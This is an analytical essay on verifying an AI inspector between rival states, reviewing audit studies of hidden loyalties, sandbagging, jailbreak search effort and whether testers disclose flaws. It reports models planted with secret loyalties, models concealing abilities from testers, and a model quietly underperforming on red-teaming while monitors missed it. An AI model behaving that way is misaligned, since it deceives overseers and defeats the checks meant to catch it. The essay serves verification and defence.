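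Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared white-box tools with queries in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, that it rarely reveals when asked. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

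| What the agent could use | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Queries | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of text fragments for the model to continue | Queries with control of the whole text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the model writes the user's messages | Queries with control of the whole text | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the tester writes the start of the answer | Queries with control of the whole text | 51.6% |
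| Chat, plus honesty steering | Weights | 22.3% |

The three batch tools performed best. In each, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results together. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. These results required control of the whole text, but the gain came from using that control on many varied inputs.

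White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest of the benchmark's four groups of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on two others. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. B should worry about this hardest group, because a state that planted a loyalty would take trouble to hide it.

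One of the 14 behaviours resembles a planted loyalty. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

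White-box tools have improved since then. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better honesty-steering tool that found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in two of the easier groups, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. This large gain only brings steering level with queries, since the best batch tool scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups in Sheshadri and colleagues' results.

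The value of access to a model's internals also depends on what is hidden in them. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) had an AI auditor investigate 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning. All three of their white-box tools helped the auditor find a bias about patients' race, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. They also found that the training used to plant a behaviour often damages a model in other ways, and that the amount of damage correlates with how well the tools work. A ranking of tools based on such models may therefore not hold for a carefully made inspector.

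### Training data

A planted loyalty often comes from examples in the training data. If B can read those examples, it does not have to guess what triggers the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this approach in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They built models of three sizes that were secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behavior, and otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

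The auditors tried five scripted query techniques, with 30 attempts for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what sets this loyalty off, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| Also whom it favours, but not what sets it off | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |

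An automated auditing agent, also limited to queries, could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones at any of these levels. Given both the beneficiary and the trigger, the agent elicited the loyalty, but some ordinary models also gave answers that looked loyal.

B would start in the bottom row, because it already suspects that the inspector would favour A. It would then have to search only for the trigger, rather than for every possible pair of trigger and beneficiary. But even with that knowledge, the best combination of technique and model succeeded in about one attempt in six, and most combinations never succeeded.

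Screening the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several training datasets, which had different proportions of planted examples, and rate how concerning each conversation was. Where 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These numbers are small, and the top rating probably missed more than half of the planted conversations, since such samples would contain about twelve, six and three of them on average, but B needs only one clear example to start an investigation.

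B should expect screening to be harder with an AI inspector. An example that teaches an inspector to pass a forbidden job would look like one of the many clerical errors in a large dataset, so it would stand out less than a conversation that encourages political violence. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to craft data that evades screening entirely.

A more basic problem is that A could leave the planted examples out of the copy of the training data it gives B. The two countries can prevent this in the joint stage of training by committing to the data before that stage starts. They can't do this for the underlying model, which A's company had already trained. Repeating that training as a check would be extremely expensive. Since the same data can produce different models, a mismatch would also prove little unless A had recorded every setting and random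 choice.

Access to training data reveals a lot, including what A's company collected and how it prepared the data. B would also want to see the training procedure, which Cen and Alur consider arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. As a compromise, B's screening model could read all the data inside the sealed testing room, and people from B would see only the examples it flagged.

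The training data can also help B find ordinary missed violations. If the data include no example of a training run split into pieces, B knows to query the inspector about such cases.

### Retraining copies

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals something it can do. An inspector that could recognise a breach but let it pass would be sandbagging. If a little extra training suddenly improves a model's performance, the model probably had the ability all along.

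*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this by the UK AI Security Institute and others. One team prepared five models, two that concealed abilities and three that were honest. Some also had odd but harmless habits, meant to mislead the testers. The testing team of three or four people received the models' weights, their results on standard tests, and a weaker model that the testers knew to be honest. They had no training data and did not know how the other team had made the models.

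In the first phase, the testers could query the models and read their internals but not retrain them. After 160 person-hours, they were right about one of the five models. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The game's rules may have encouraged them to overstate their confidence. One of the honest models was a copy of their own trusted model, padded to look larger. Its weakness looked suspicious because they had expected a larger model to perform better.

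In the second phase, the testers had 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. They trained a copy of each model they examined on a single correct answer to a test question, then repeated the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it as a sandbagger, and the testers cleared one of the honest models. But they dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger because they ran out of time to retrain it on the one test where it was hiding an ability. Their final score was two out of five, slightly worse than chance.

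Later analysis showed that retraining on that test would have raised the second sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it. But some honest models also improved, including the trusted one, which gained 10 points on one test. Retraining is therefore better at bringing out a hidden ability than at proving that a model was sandbagging.

The testers also had good evidence in the first phase that they did not use. Their probes indicated deception in Cedar on test after test, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as double negatives, so the testers did not trust them enough. The probes also had an easier task than they would between rivals, because the rules barred the team preparing the models from training them specifically to defeat white-box tools, and nobody could enforce that rule on A.

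With one testing team and so few models, the experiment can't give a detection rate. The second phase gave the team more time as well as more access, although the discovery about Cedar came directly from retraining.

B could use the same method on the inspector by training a copy on one correctly judged case of a split training run, then checking whether the copy catches other split runs that the original missed. If the copy did much better, B would have reason to ask why the original had missed them. But B would have to think of testing split runs first, because in the experiment, training a selective sandbagger on other tasks did not reveal what it was hiding.

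Since retraining removed the sandbagging every time, it is worth retraining the inspector on correct examples during joint development. A and B would still need to investigate the inspector, because the examples might never set off a loyalty with an unusual trigger. They would also need to test the retrained inspector.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use retraining differently in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained known behaviours into hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. A tester can attach the add-on to an unfamiliar model built on the same base and ask that model to describe its behaviour. On the AuditBench models, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead is small at best, because Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for the best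 query tool.

With the add-on attached, the British institute's two sandbagging models described behaviour like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the add-on often invents faults, so B could use its output to choose further tests, but not to accuse A.

Retraining doesn't require B to own the weights. A could run a service that accepts training examples and returns answers from the altered copy, but A would then see the examples and learn what B suspects. In the sealed testing room, B could retrain copies without A handing over the weights or B revealing its examples to A.

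### Does more access always help?

When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, outside testers of the leading models had, as far as was publicly known, worked mainly through queries. They argued that a tester with white-box access can still send queries, and so gains options without losing any. They also pointed out that researchers had developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time by using the weights of an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed one.

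The best query tools beat the white-box tools in AuditBench, but this doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. They asked what access makes possible, while Sheshadri and colleagues measured what one agent achieved with a fixed amount of effort. Access to the weights can't lower the best result a tester could achieve, though it can lower the actual result if the tester wastes time on a misleading tool, as the agent did with honesty steering. A stronger investigator might waste less time, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that tool design may matter less as agents improve.

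More access therefore always lets a tester do more, but testers given more access have not always done better. B should begin by securing complete control of the input text and a large allowance of queries, which have the best experimental support and expose the least. The case for weights, training data and retraining rests mostly on planted loyalties, which queries have been bad at detecting. Casper and colleagues also concluded that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. AuditBench supports this conclusion. If B announced that its white-box test had found nothing, that would mean little unless B also said which tools it had used, which B may want to keep secret.

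### Testing as practice for cheating

All of this assumes that access helps the tester and that the only harm to the other side is the exposure of some trade secrets. The greater risk between rivals is that B could use whatever fools the inspector to hide a real breach, whereas a company's outside auditor has no breach of its own to hide.

Deeper access makes this worse. If B may only send queries in a supervised room, each attempt takes time and counts against a limit. If B had the weights in its own laboratory, it could search automatically for as long as it liked, and A would not know how hard B had looked or what it had found. For either side, the access that gives the most reassurance about the other's honesty also makes it easiest to be dishonest.

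One remedy is to allow white-box work and retraining only in the sealed testing room. Casper and colleagues recommend secure rooms at the developer's site. They also describe systems that let a tester run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. They discuss another proposal in which testers would develop their methods elsewhere on a mock model and bring only the finished tests, reducing their time with the real one. These measures should protect fairly well against theft of a company's model. They do less to stop a tester from remembering a weakness and passing it on, since it may be simple enough to describe in one sentence. Confidentiality contracts, which Casper and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, would not deter an intelligence service.

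The countries could also agree that no tester keeps a copy. This would stop B from continuing the search after the test or rehearsing a particular deception before using it. B would lose little, because it needs only the fingerprint to confirm that A has installed the tested model.

However, the rule would restrict B much more than A. A's company has had the underlying model from the beginning and could have hidden copies of it. The inspector has been trained further since then, but A can still practise attacks on a closely related model. B could also practise on any model that resembles the inspector, because attacks that work on one model often work on another.

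### Testing some siblings and deploying another

A more ambitious remedy is to train several inspectors with the same data, instructions and training method but different random choices, such as the order of the examples. Both countries would attack some of these sibling models as hard as they liked. They would then draw one of the others at random and install it, so neither country would have practised on the inspector that reads its records.

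Tests on sibling models are good evidence about their shared training recipe. A loyalty caused by planted examples in the training data, or a blind spot caused by a gap in it, will probably appear in the tested siblings as well as in the deployed model.

Siblings are weaker evidence about anything that varies between them. Cen and Alur stress that models trained on the same data can differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness. One sibling might catch split training runs while another misses them. Suppose each sibling has the same independent chance of a serious flaw, and B's tests always find such flaws. If B tests five siblings and finds nothing, the chance that the deployed one is flawed could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level, because five clean siblings in a row would occur about 5% of the time at that rate. B would have to test 59 siblings to bring this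 limit down to 5%. Real tests miss some flaws, so the actual limits are higher.

Training 59 large models from scratch would not be feasible. The siblings could instead share the underlying model from A's company and differ only in the joint training at the end, which is far cheaper. They would then be more alike, so B would learn more about the deployed model from its tests. But B's tricks would also be more likely to work on the deployed model.

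The central problem with the idea is that whatever makes siblings similar enough for a clean result to carry over also lets weaknesses carry over. Ideally, siblings would share any loyalty but have different accidental blind spots. This is conceivable, since a loyalty planted in the data is systematic and a blind spot may be due to chance. But the attacks that Casper and colleagues describe are discouraging, because they carried over between models from different companies, which have much less in common than siblings do.

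Siblings are still useful if the countries do some testing on the deployed one. They could jointly run it on ordinary records with known answers to confirm that it is about as accurate as the tested siblings. This would catch a sibling that had turned out badly, without giving either country much practice at fooling it. It would not catch a loyalty that someone had added to that sibling alone. To guard against that, the countries have to watch the training of every sibling, commit to each one as soon as it is finished, and only then choose at random which one to deploy.

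### Access for each failure, and for each country

| Failure | Access to ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | Queries with forged records, then retraining of copies on a few correct examples | The tester has to think of the type of breach |
| False alarm | Queries with each country's own lawful records | Past records may not include future accidents |
| Leak | Queries with paired records, including the timing of answers, plus the code of the output filter | Pairs reveal only the secrets they were designed to vary |
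| Planted loyalty | Training data, control of the whole input text, weights and retraining, all in the sealed testing room | Every method can miss it, and A may withhold planted data |

A treaty would normally give both countries the same access rights. If A's company built the underlying model, identical rights would favour A, because A already has the weights and the training data and has had years to learn where the model fails. If both countries could only send queries, for example, B could learn about the model only from those queries, while A could also use what it already had.

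The difference also affects how well each country can detect the other's tampering. A can compare versions of its model from before and after B's engineers worked on it, but B has no clean earlier version of A's model to compare. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training, and inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than by querying the model.

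Shenoy and colleagues measured a similar gap when they tested their add-on on two hidden behaviours. When the behaviours were newly added to the model the add-on had been trained for, the model described them in 22% and 26% of its responses. When they had been in that model from the start, the figures fell to 8% and 10%. A therefore has the easier task, because it is checking what B's engineers added, while B has to look for something that may have been there from the start.

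The agreement should therefore aim to give both countries equal knowledge, which requires granting them different rights. B should get the underlying model's training data, white-box access to the model and the right to retrain it, all inside the sealed testing room. A already owns that model and needs no new rights over it. For the joint stage of training, both countries should have identical access to the data, the logs and every intermediate version, because either could have planted something during that stage.

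A may object that this gives B the secrets of A's company for nothing. A could instead offer a less valuable model, such as an older one, if it were good enough for the work. The countries could also start from a published model that neither built. A would then have no head start and no weights to protect, though both countries could practise on the model at home.

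## Setting the amount and length of testing

Access rights are of little use without the time and computing power to exercise them. A and B need separate budgets for the two parts of an acceptance test, sampling and searching. In sampling, testers run the inspector on ordinary records and count its errors, and a simple formula gives the number of records they need. In searching, they look for the worst case, such as a phrase that makes the inspector pass any job. No formula gives the budget for searching, and even a very large sample can't make up for a poor search.

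### How many clean tests an error rate takes

Suppose B wants to show that the inspector raises a false alarm on fewer than one lawful record in a thousand. Call the true false-alarm rate p. A randomly chosen lawful record then has a chance of 1 − p of causing no alarm, and n such records have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. B picks n so that an inspector with a rate as high as p would get through the whole test without an alarm only 5% of the time:

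(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a false-alarm rate p of one in a thousand, the number of records needed is n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or just over 2,994. B therefore needs to test 2,995 lawful records without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below p. For small rates, n is very close to 3/p.

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | False alarms a day at that rate, with one million items screened |
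|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

The last column matters because Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Testers would need about 300,000 clean tests to show a false alarm rate below one in 100,000. Even that rate would mean ten false alarms a day for every million workloads screened daily, and each could start a dispute about whether somebody is cheating. To show that false alarms would come less than once a month at that volume, the testers would need about 90 million clean tests.

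A trial run could supply samples of that size. An inspector that screens a million records a day can screen 300,000 in about seven hours. If A and B ran it for a month without acting on its reports, and it raised no false alarms in 30 million records, they could rule out a false alarm rate above one in ten million. Even at that rate, there could be a false alarm every ten days, so the agreement needs a routine way to investigate alarms however long the test lasts.

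A test that permits no false alarms will also reject many good inspectors. An inspector with a true false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, would raise at least one false alarm in 2,995 records 26% of the time. The countries could instead allow one false alarm in about 4,740 records, or two in about 6,300, and keep the same 95% confidence. The good inspector would then fail about 8% of the time under the first rule and 3% under the second. The countries have to choose the rule before testing starts, because otherwise a party that dislikes the result can keep adding records until it gets a better one.

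### Where the formula stops working

The formula holds only if the test records are drawn at random from the records the inspector will read in use, and if next year's records resemble this year's. Errors must also be independent. Three thousand records from one project, all in the same format, are closer to one test than to 3,000 independent tests. Someone must notice every error, which is fairly easy for false alarms because the testers need to examine only the records the inspector reports. The inspector must also behave the same way in a test as in use.

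These conditions are reasonable for false alarms, since an honest engineer does not write logs to confuse the inspector. They do not hold for missed violations, because a cheating party chooses what the inspector reads. If A has planted a trigger phrase, the inspector's error rate on the records A wants to hide is 100%, even if it is one in 100,000 on random records.

B can still forge 2,995 breaches and check whether the inspector catches them all. If it does, that would show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand of the breaches B's forgers tend to produce, which is useful evidence against carelessness and clumsy cheating.

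The miss rate can be much higher than the false-alarm rate, because a secret training run leaves many records. If a run leaves 50 records and the inspector has only a 10% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Cankaya likewise asks for a sufficient chance of detection and a low rate of false alarms. But the calculation again assumes that each miss is independent of the others. A cheat who has found a trick that works will use it on every record, and the inspector will miss all 50.

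### Why hours say little about a search

The testers in the British auditing game spent 160 person-hours and were right about one model in five, so many hours of testing don't guarantee a good search. Other red-team programmes have published how much effort it took to find a first failure. Most of these figures concern jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests, much as one trick might make an inspector pass every kind of breach.

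The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the times its experts took on two leading models released six months apart. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, estimated the financial cost. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four models, which its staff attacked with several hundred thousand automated prompts. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports the outcome.

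| Target | Effort | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's earlier model | 10 minutes of expert time | Found, from a publicly known weakness |
| AISI's later model | Over 7 hours of expert time | Found, by a new method |
| The weakest of FAR.AI's four models | $58 | Found |
| The two strongest of FAR.AI's four models | An estimated $14,000 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5, in the bug bounty | Over 1,000 hours | None found |

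If AISI had stopped testing after an hour, the earlier model would have failed and the later one would have passed. After a full working day, both would have failed. Whether a model passes therefore depends on how long it is tested as well as on the model itself. By the time of its report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The skill of the searchers matters at least as much as the hours. FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and on some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reports times from about 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' models. B can't guess from an inspector's general ability where it would fall in such a range. AISI found almost no correlation between models' scores on a science test and their resistance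 to attack.

Hours of testing are even harder to interpret when the testers are AIs. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. B's logs could show a million attempted attacks even if B's AI testers were barely trying. To check for this, B could hide flaws in some practice models, mix these models in with the real inspector, and discard the results of any AI tester that misses the easy flaws.

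FAR.AI calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the same applies to a search by B that finds nothing. Such a search gives a rough lower limit on what an attacker of similar skill would have to spend. A state can spend far more than any test will cost, and can keep searching for years.

### Rating the effort behind an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, has a better measure of effort than hours. Evaluators score an attack on five factors, with more points for a harder attack. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists the factors as time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The point ranges below come from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, except for equipment, where the score rises as the tools become more specialised.

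| Factor | Points | What it would mean for an AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | How long the search takes |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | The skill of the people and their AI testers |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Whether the attacker has seen the weights or training data |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | How many queries the attacker can make, and whether anyone is watching |
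| Equipment | Varies | AI chips and attack software |

Leaving equipment aside, an attack scores 1 if a layman works it out in under a week, from public information and with unlimited access. It scores 48 if it takes several experts more than six months and requires critical secrets and difficult access. European certifiers still use this approach. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has similar headings.

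A and B could use the five factors twice. Before the test, they would describe the search budget by who the testers are, what they may see, how many queries they get, which tools they have and how much time they have. Afterwards, A and B would rate each successful attack using the same factors, and the inspector would fail if any serious attack scored below an agreed number.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it, then adds the two scores. A and B should keep them apart. Otherwise, a trigger phrase that took six months to find but a second to type could get a fairly high total. That would be misleading, because a state has to find the phrase only once and can then use it every day. If A planted the phrase, A did not have to search for it at all,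 so the work of finding a planted loyalty should count as zero.

### Deciding when to stop

A country that is secretly breaking the rules has a reason to stall the tests, since it gains from every month without an inspector. Rushing them can help a country that has already found a way to fool the inspector and wants it to pass quickly.

A fixed deadline is the simplest stopping rule. The European standard described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work in each task, so that evaluators can plan their work to fit a set time. A could use up B's time by delivering machines late or letting the power fail in the sealed testing room, so the clock should run only while B has the access that A promised. That rule gives B a reason to invent faults, so both countries should sign a log of every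 outage and agree on a maximum total extension. B might also save a serious finding for the last day, when A has no time to respond, so the schedule should include separate time for repairs.

Under a fixed compute budget, each country gets a set number of chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. A then gains nothing by delivering late, because B keeps any chip-hours it has not used. But B could stall by never using the last of them, so the budget needs an expiry date. B could also rush the testing by using up its chip-hours on worthless runs. A has little defence against this except a thorough search of its own, which might find the trick B is hiding.

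The third possible rule ends the search after a set period without new findings. This has some basis in statistics. If testers have been finding flaws at random, about one every ten days, a gap of 30 days would occur by chance only 5% of the time. A gap that long suggests that their current methods will find few further flaws, though a new method could find more. Either side could easily abuse the rule. If B has already found twelve trivial flaws, it can report one every 29 days and keep the test going for almost a year. A can slow the queries until B finds nothing for a month. To prevent this, the rule should restart the count only for serious flaws, and should count a day without findings only if the testers had full access and used a minimum amount of compute. Even then, the test needs a final deadline.

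The last rule, restarting the test after each repair, is the soundest in principle, because a repaired inspector is a new package that nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one round of repair and retesting. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, trained a new filter, and had government researchers test it. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The filter blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more innocent requests.

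If A and B repaired an inspector in the same way, they would have to repeat the false-alarm sampling as well as the search. The new sample needs fresh records, because engineers may have used the old ones to make the repair. It also has to be larger. An inspector whose error rate is exactly at the limit passes a single sample 5% of the time. Over five attempts, with repairs that achieve nothing, its chance of passing at least once rises to 23%. To keep that chance within 5% over three attempts, each sample should allow only a 1.67% chance of a lucky pass. Ruling out an error rate of one in 100,000 then takes about 409,000 clean tests instead of 300,000.

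Restarts are also the easiest way to stall. If every repair led to a new 18-week test, five small repairs would add 90 weeks. A party in a hurry might instead call a major change minor to avoid a retest. The countries should therefore make small repairs in batches, limit the number of rounds, and use the fingerprint to check whether anything has changed.

A and B also have to agree in advance which flaws are serious enough to require a repair. Anthropic considered the Amazon bypass minor, because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, but the government had treated it as grounds for export controls. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Under the draft, reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. That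 rule is sensible for a company deciding how quickly to respond, but between rivals it would let B rate every small flaw as critical. A and B should therefore settle the scoring rules before testing, with worked examples, and leave no room for discretion.

### When one side has better testers

Equal budgets don't produce equal tests, though they are easy to defend in a negotiation. In AISI's trials of hacking ability, an improved set of tools and instructions needed only about 13% of the text budget that a basic set needed to reach the same success rate. If A's testers had that advantage over B's, B would need almost eight times as much computing power as A to match them. Extra computing power would not help with flaws that B's AI testers aren't capable of finding.

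A could lend B its stronger AI testers, but B would then be relying on A's model to find a loyalty that A might have planted. The countries could also measure each side's skill on a practice model and allow the weaker side more testing, though this would give each side a reason to do badly in the practice.

A simpler rule would set the same minimum and generous maximum amount of testing for both countries, and let each choose and pay for its own testing within those limits. The minimum would make it harder for B to accept the inspector after a token test, then reject an unwelcome report because nobody had tested the inspector properly. If A's company built the underlying model, A has a head start, which is a good reason to give B a higher maximum. But A would object that the extra testing gives B more practice at fooling the inspector.

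### A sample schedule

The schedule below is illustrative, and its figures do not come from any treaty or standard. It assumes that each country has 128 AI chips in a sealed testing room and that the inspector takes six minutes on one chip to judge a record.

| Phase | Weeks | Work | Staff per country | Chip-hours per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | Check the fingerprints, score example flaws, try out tools on a practice model | 12 | Up to 10,000 |
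| Sampling | 5–6 | Run 409,000 lawful records and 4,100 forged breaches | 8 | About 41,000 |
| Search | 7–18 | Attack the inspector | 25 | 125,000 to 250,000 |
| First repair round | 19–24 | Two weeks of repairs, two of fresh sampling, two of renewed search | 20 | Up to 84,000 |
| Second repair round | 25–30 | The same | 20 | Up to 84,000 |
| Decision | 31–32 | Each country accepts or rejects the inspector | 5 | None |

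The two countries test at the same time, in separate rooms. Each runs the lawful sample on its own records, so neither has to show them to the other. The search phase takes about 12,000 person-hours per country if everyone works a 40-hour week.

A country may end its search from week 12 if it has used its minimum chip-hours and gone four weeks without finding a new serious flaw. Otherwise, the search ends in week 18. Time lost to an outage doesn't count for the affected country, up to a total of three weeks. If neither country reports a serious flaw and both samples are clean, the countries skip the repair rounds and decide in week 19. If a serious flaw remains after the second repair round, they reject the inspector and start again with a new one.

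The repair rounds deal only with flaws that a tester chooses to report, and neither country can force the other to report what it has found.

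## Deciding whether findings are shared

Suppose B discovers that the inspector overlooks any training run whose logs record time in an unusual format. If B reports the flaw, engineers will repair it. But B could instead say nothing, accept the inspector, and use that format whenever it wants to hide a run.

### When hiding a flaw pays

B's choice depends mainly on whether A knows about the flaw too. If A doesn't know, hiding it gains B an amount V, the value of being able to break the rules unseen. If A does know, hiding it costs B an amount L, because A can catch B using the trick, or use the same trick against B. Call q the chance that A already knows the flaw or will find it while B is relying on it. If disclosure is worth zero to B, hiding is worth, on average,

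(1 − q)V − qL

This is above zero whenever

q < V / (V + L)

If B has three times as much to lose as to gain, so that V = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 1/4. B hides the flaw if it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that A knows or will find out.

Disclosure is rarely worth exactly zero to B. B benefits because a repair stops A from using the trick, but B's report may show A how B tests. If the net benefit of disclosure is D, the threshold becomes (V − D)/(V + L), which falls to 12.5% when D is 0.5 and rises to 37.5% when D is −0.5. Even a country that intends to keep the agreement may value a hidden trick as insurance against cheating by the other side.

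The incentive depends on the type of flaw. B will normally report false alarms on its own records, because it gains nothing by hiding them. If B finds a loyalty that A planted, A already knows about it, so q is 1 and B should report it or reject the inspector. But B has a motive to stay silent about a blind spot that any cheat could use or a leak of A's secrets, as does A about a loyalty it planted. For A, q is the chance that B finds that loyalty, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, auditors limited to queries usually found nothing.

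### How often a rival finds the same flaw

The nearest data on q concern software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider misuse a computer. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report from the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits, or programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. According to *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), the chance that somebody else would discover one of the vulnerabilities was under 1% within ninety days and 5.7% within a year, and 40% became public over the whole period. At these rates, with a threshold of 25%, B would hide a flaw it meant to use next year but might report one it would have to keep secret for a decade.

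Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. They examined over 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted one as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The corrected overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome duplicates in their first version came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same thing twice. A critic, in the blog post *Did not ever look at the data* (2017), attributed the remaining high numbers to fuzzers, tools that feed a program generated inputs until it fails. But A and B would both use automated attacks, so they need to know how much automated searches overlap.

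All of the one-year and overall rates are below 25%. They also count discovery by anyone, while B worries about only one rival, so the rate for B could be even lower. Clary quotes two security specialists who saw no clear evidence that the vulnerabilities Russia and China use overlap with those of American intelligence. But intelligence agencies can choose among thousands of programs, while A and B would spend months attacking the same inspector.

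AI tools seem to have raised the rate since 2017. In a mailing-list discussion among open-source developers in April 2026, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that everyone should treat a flaw found by a language model as already public. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, supported this from experience at the software company Red Hat, where independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before a repair was out. Greg KH (2026), replying for the Linux kernel, described duplicates arriving within a few days. Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. The company ROI AI (2026) disagreed, because none of its dozen or so reports to one large project had yet been called a duplicate. These are impressions, but a duplicate rate of one third would be enough to change B's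 decision.

Experiments suggest that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) asked ten small, cheap models to find 95 flaws that an AI system had already found. Each model made four attempts at each flaw. With a short briefing on the code, the models found 54% on average, and the best found 65 of the 95. However, the models were told which files to read, which is a great help. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three larger models the same help with six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

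In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search 12 components of Windows for flaws, without source code or hints about what to find. They recorded 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of these, another model had examined the same part of the program by the same stage of its own search but never reported a flaw there.

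In the model, a loss L of at least V(1 − q)/q would deter B from hiding a flaw.

| Evidence | Rediscovery rate | Loss needed, as a multiple of V |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, within one year | 5.7% | 16.5 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| Bagnall's estimate for Samba | About 33% | 2.0 |
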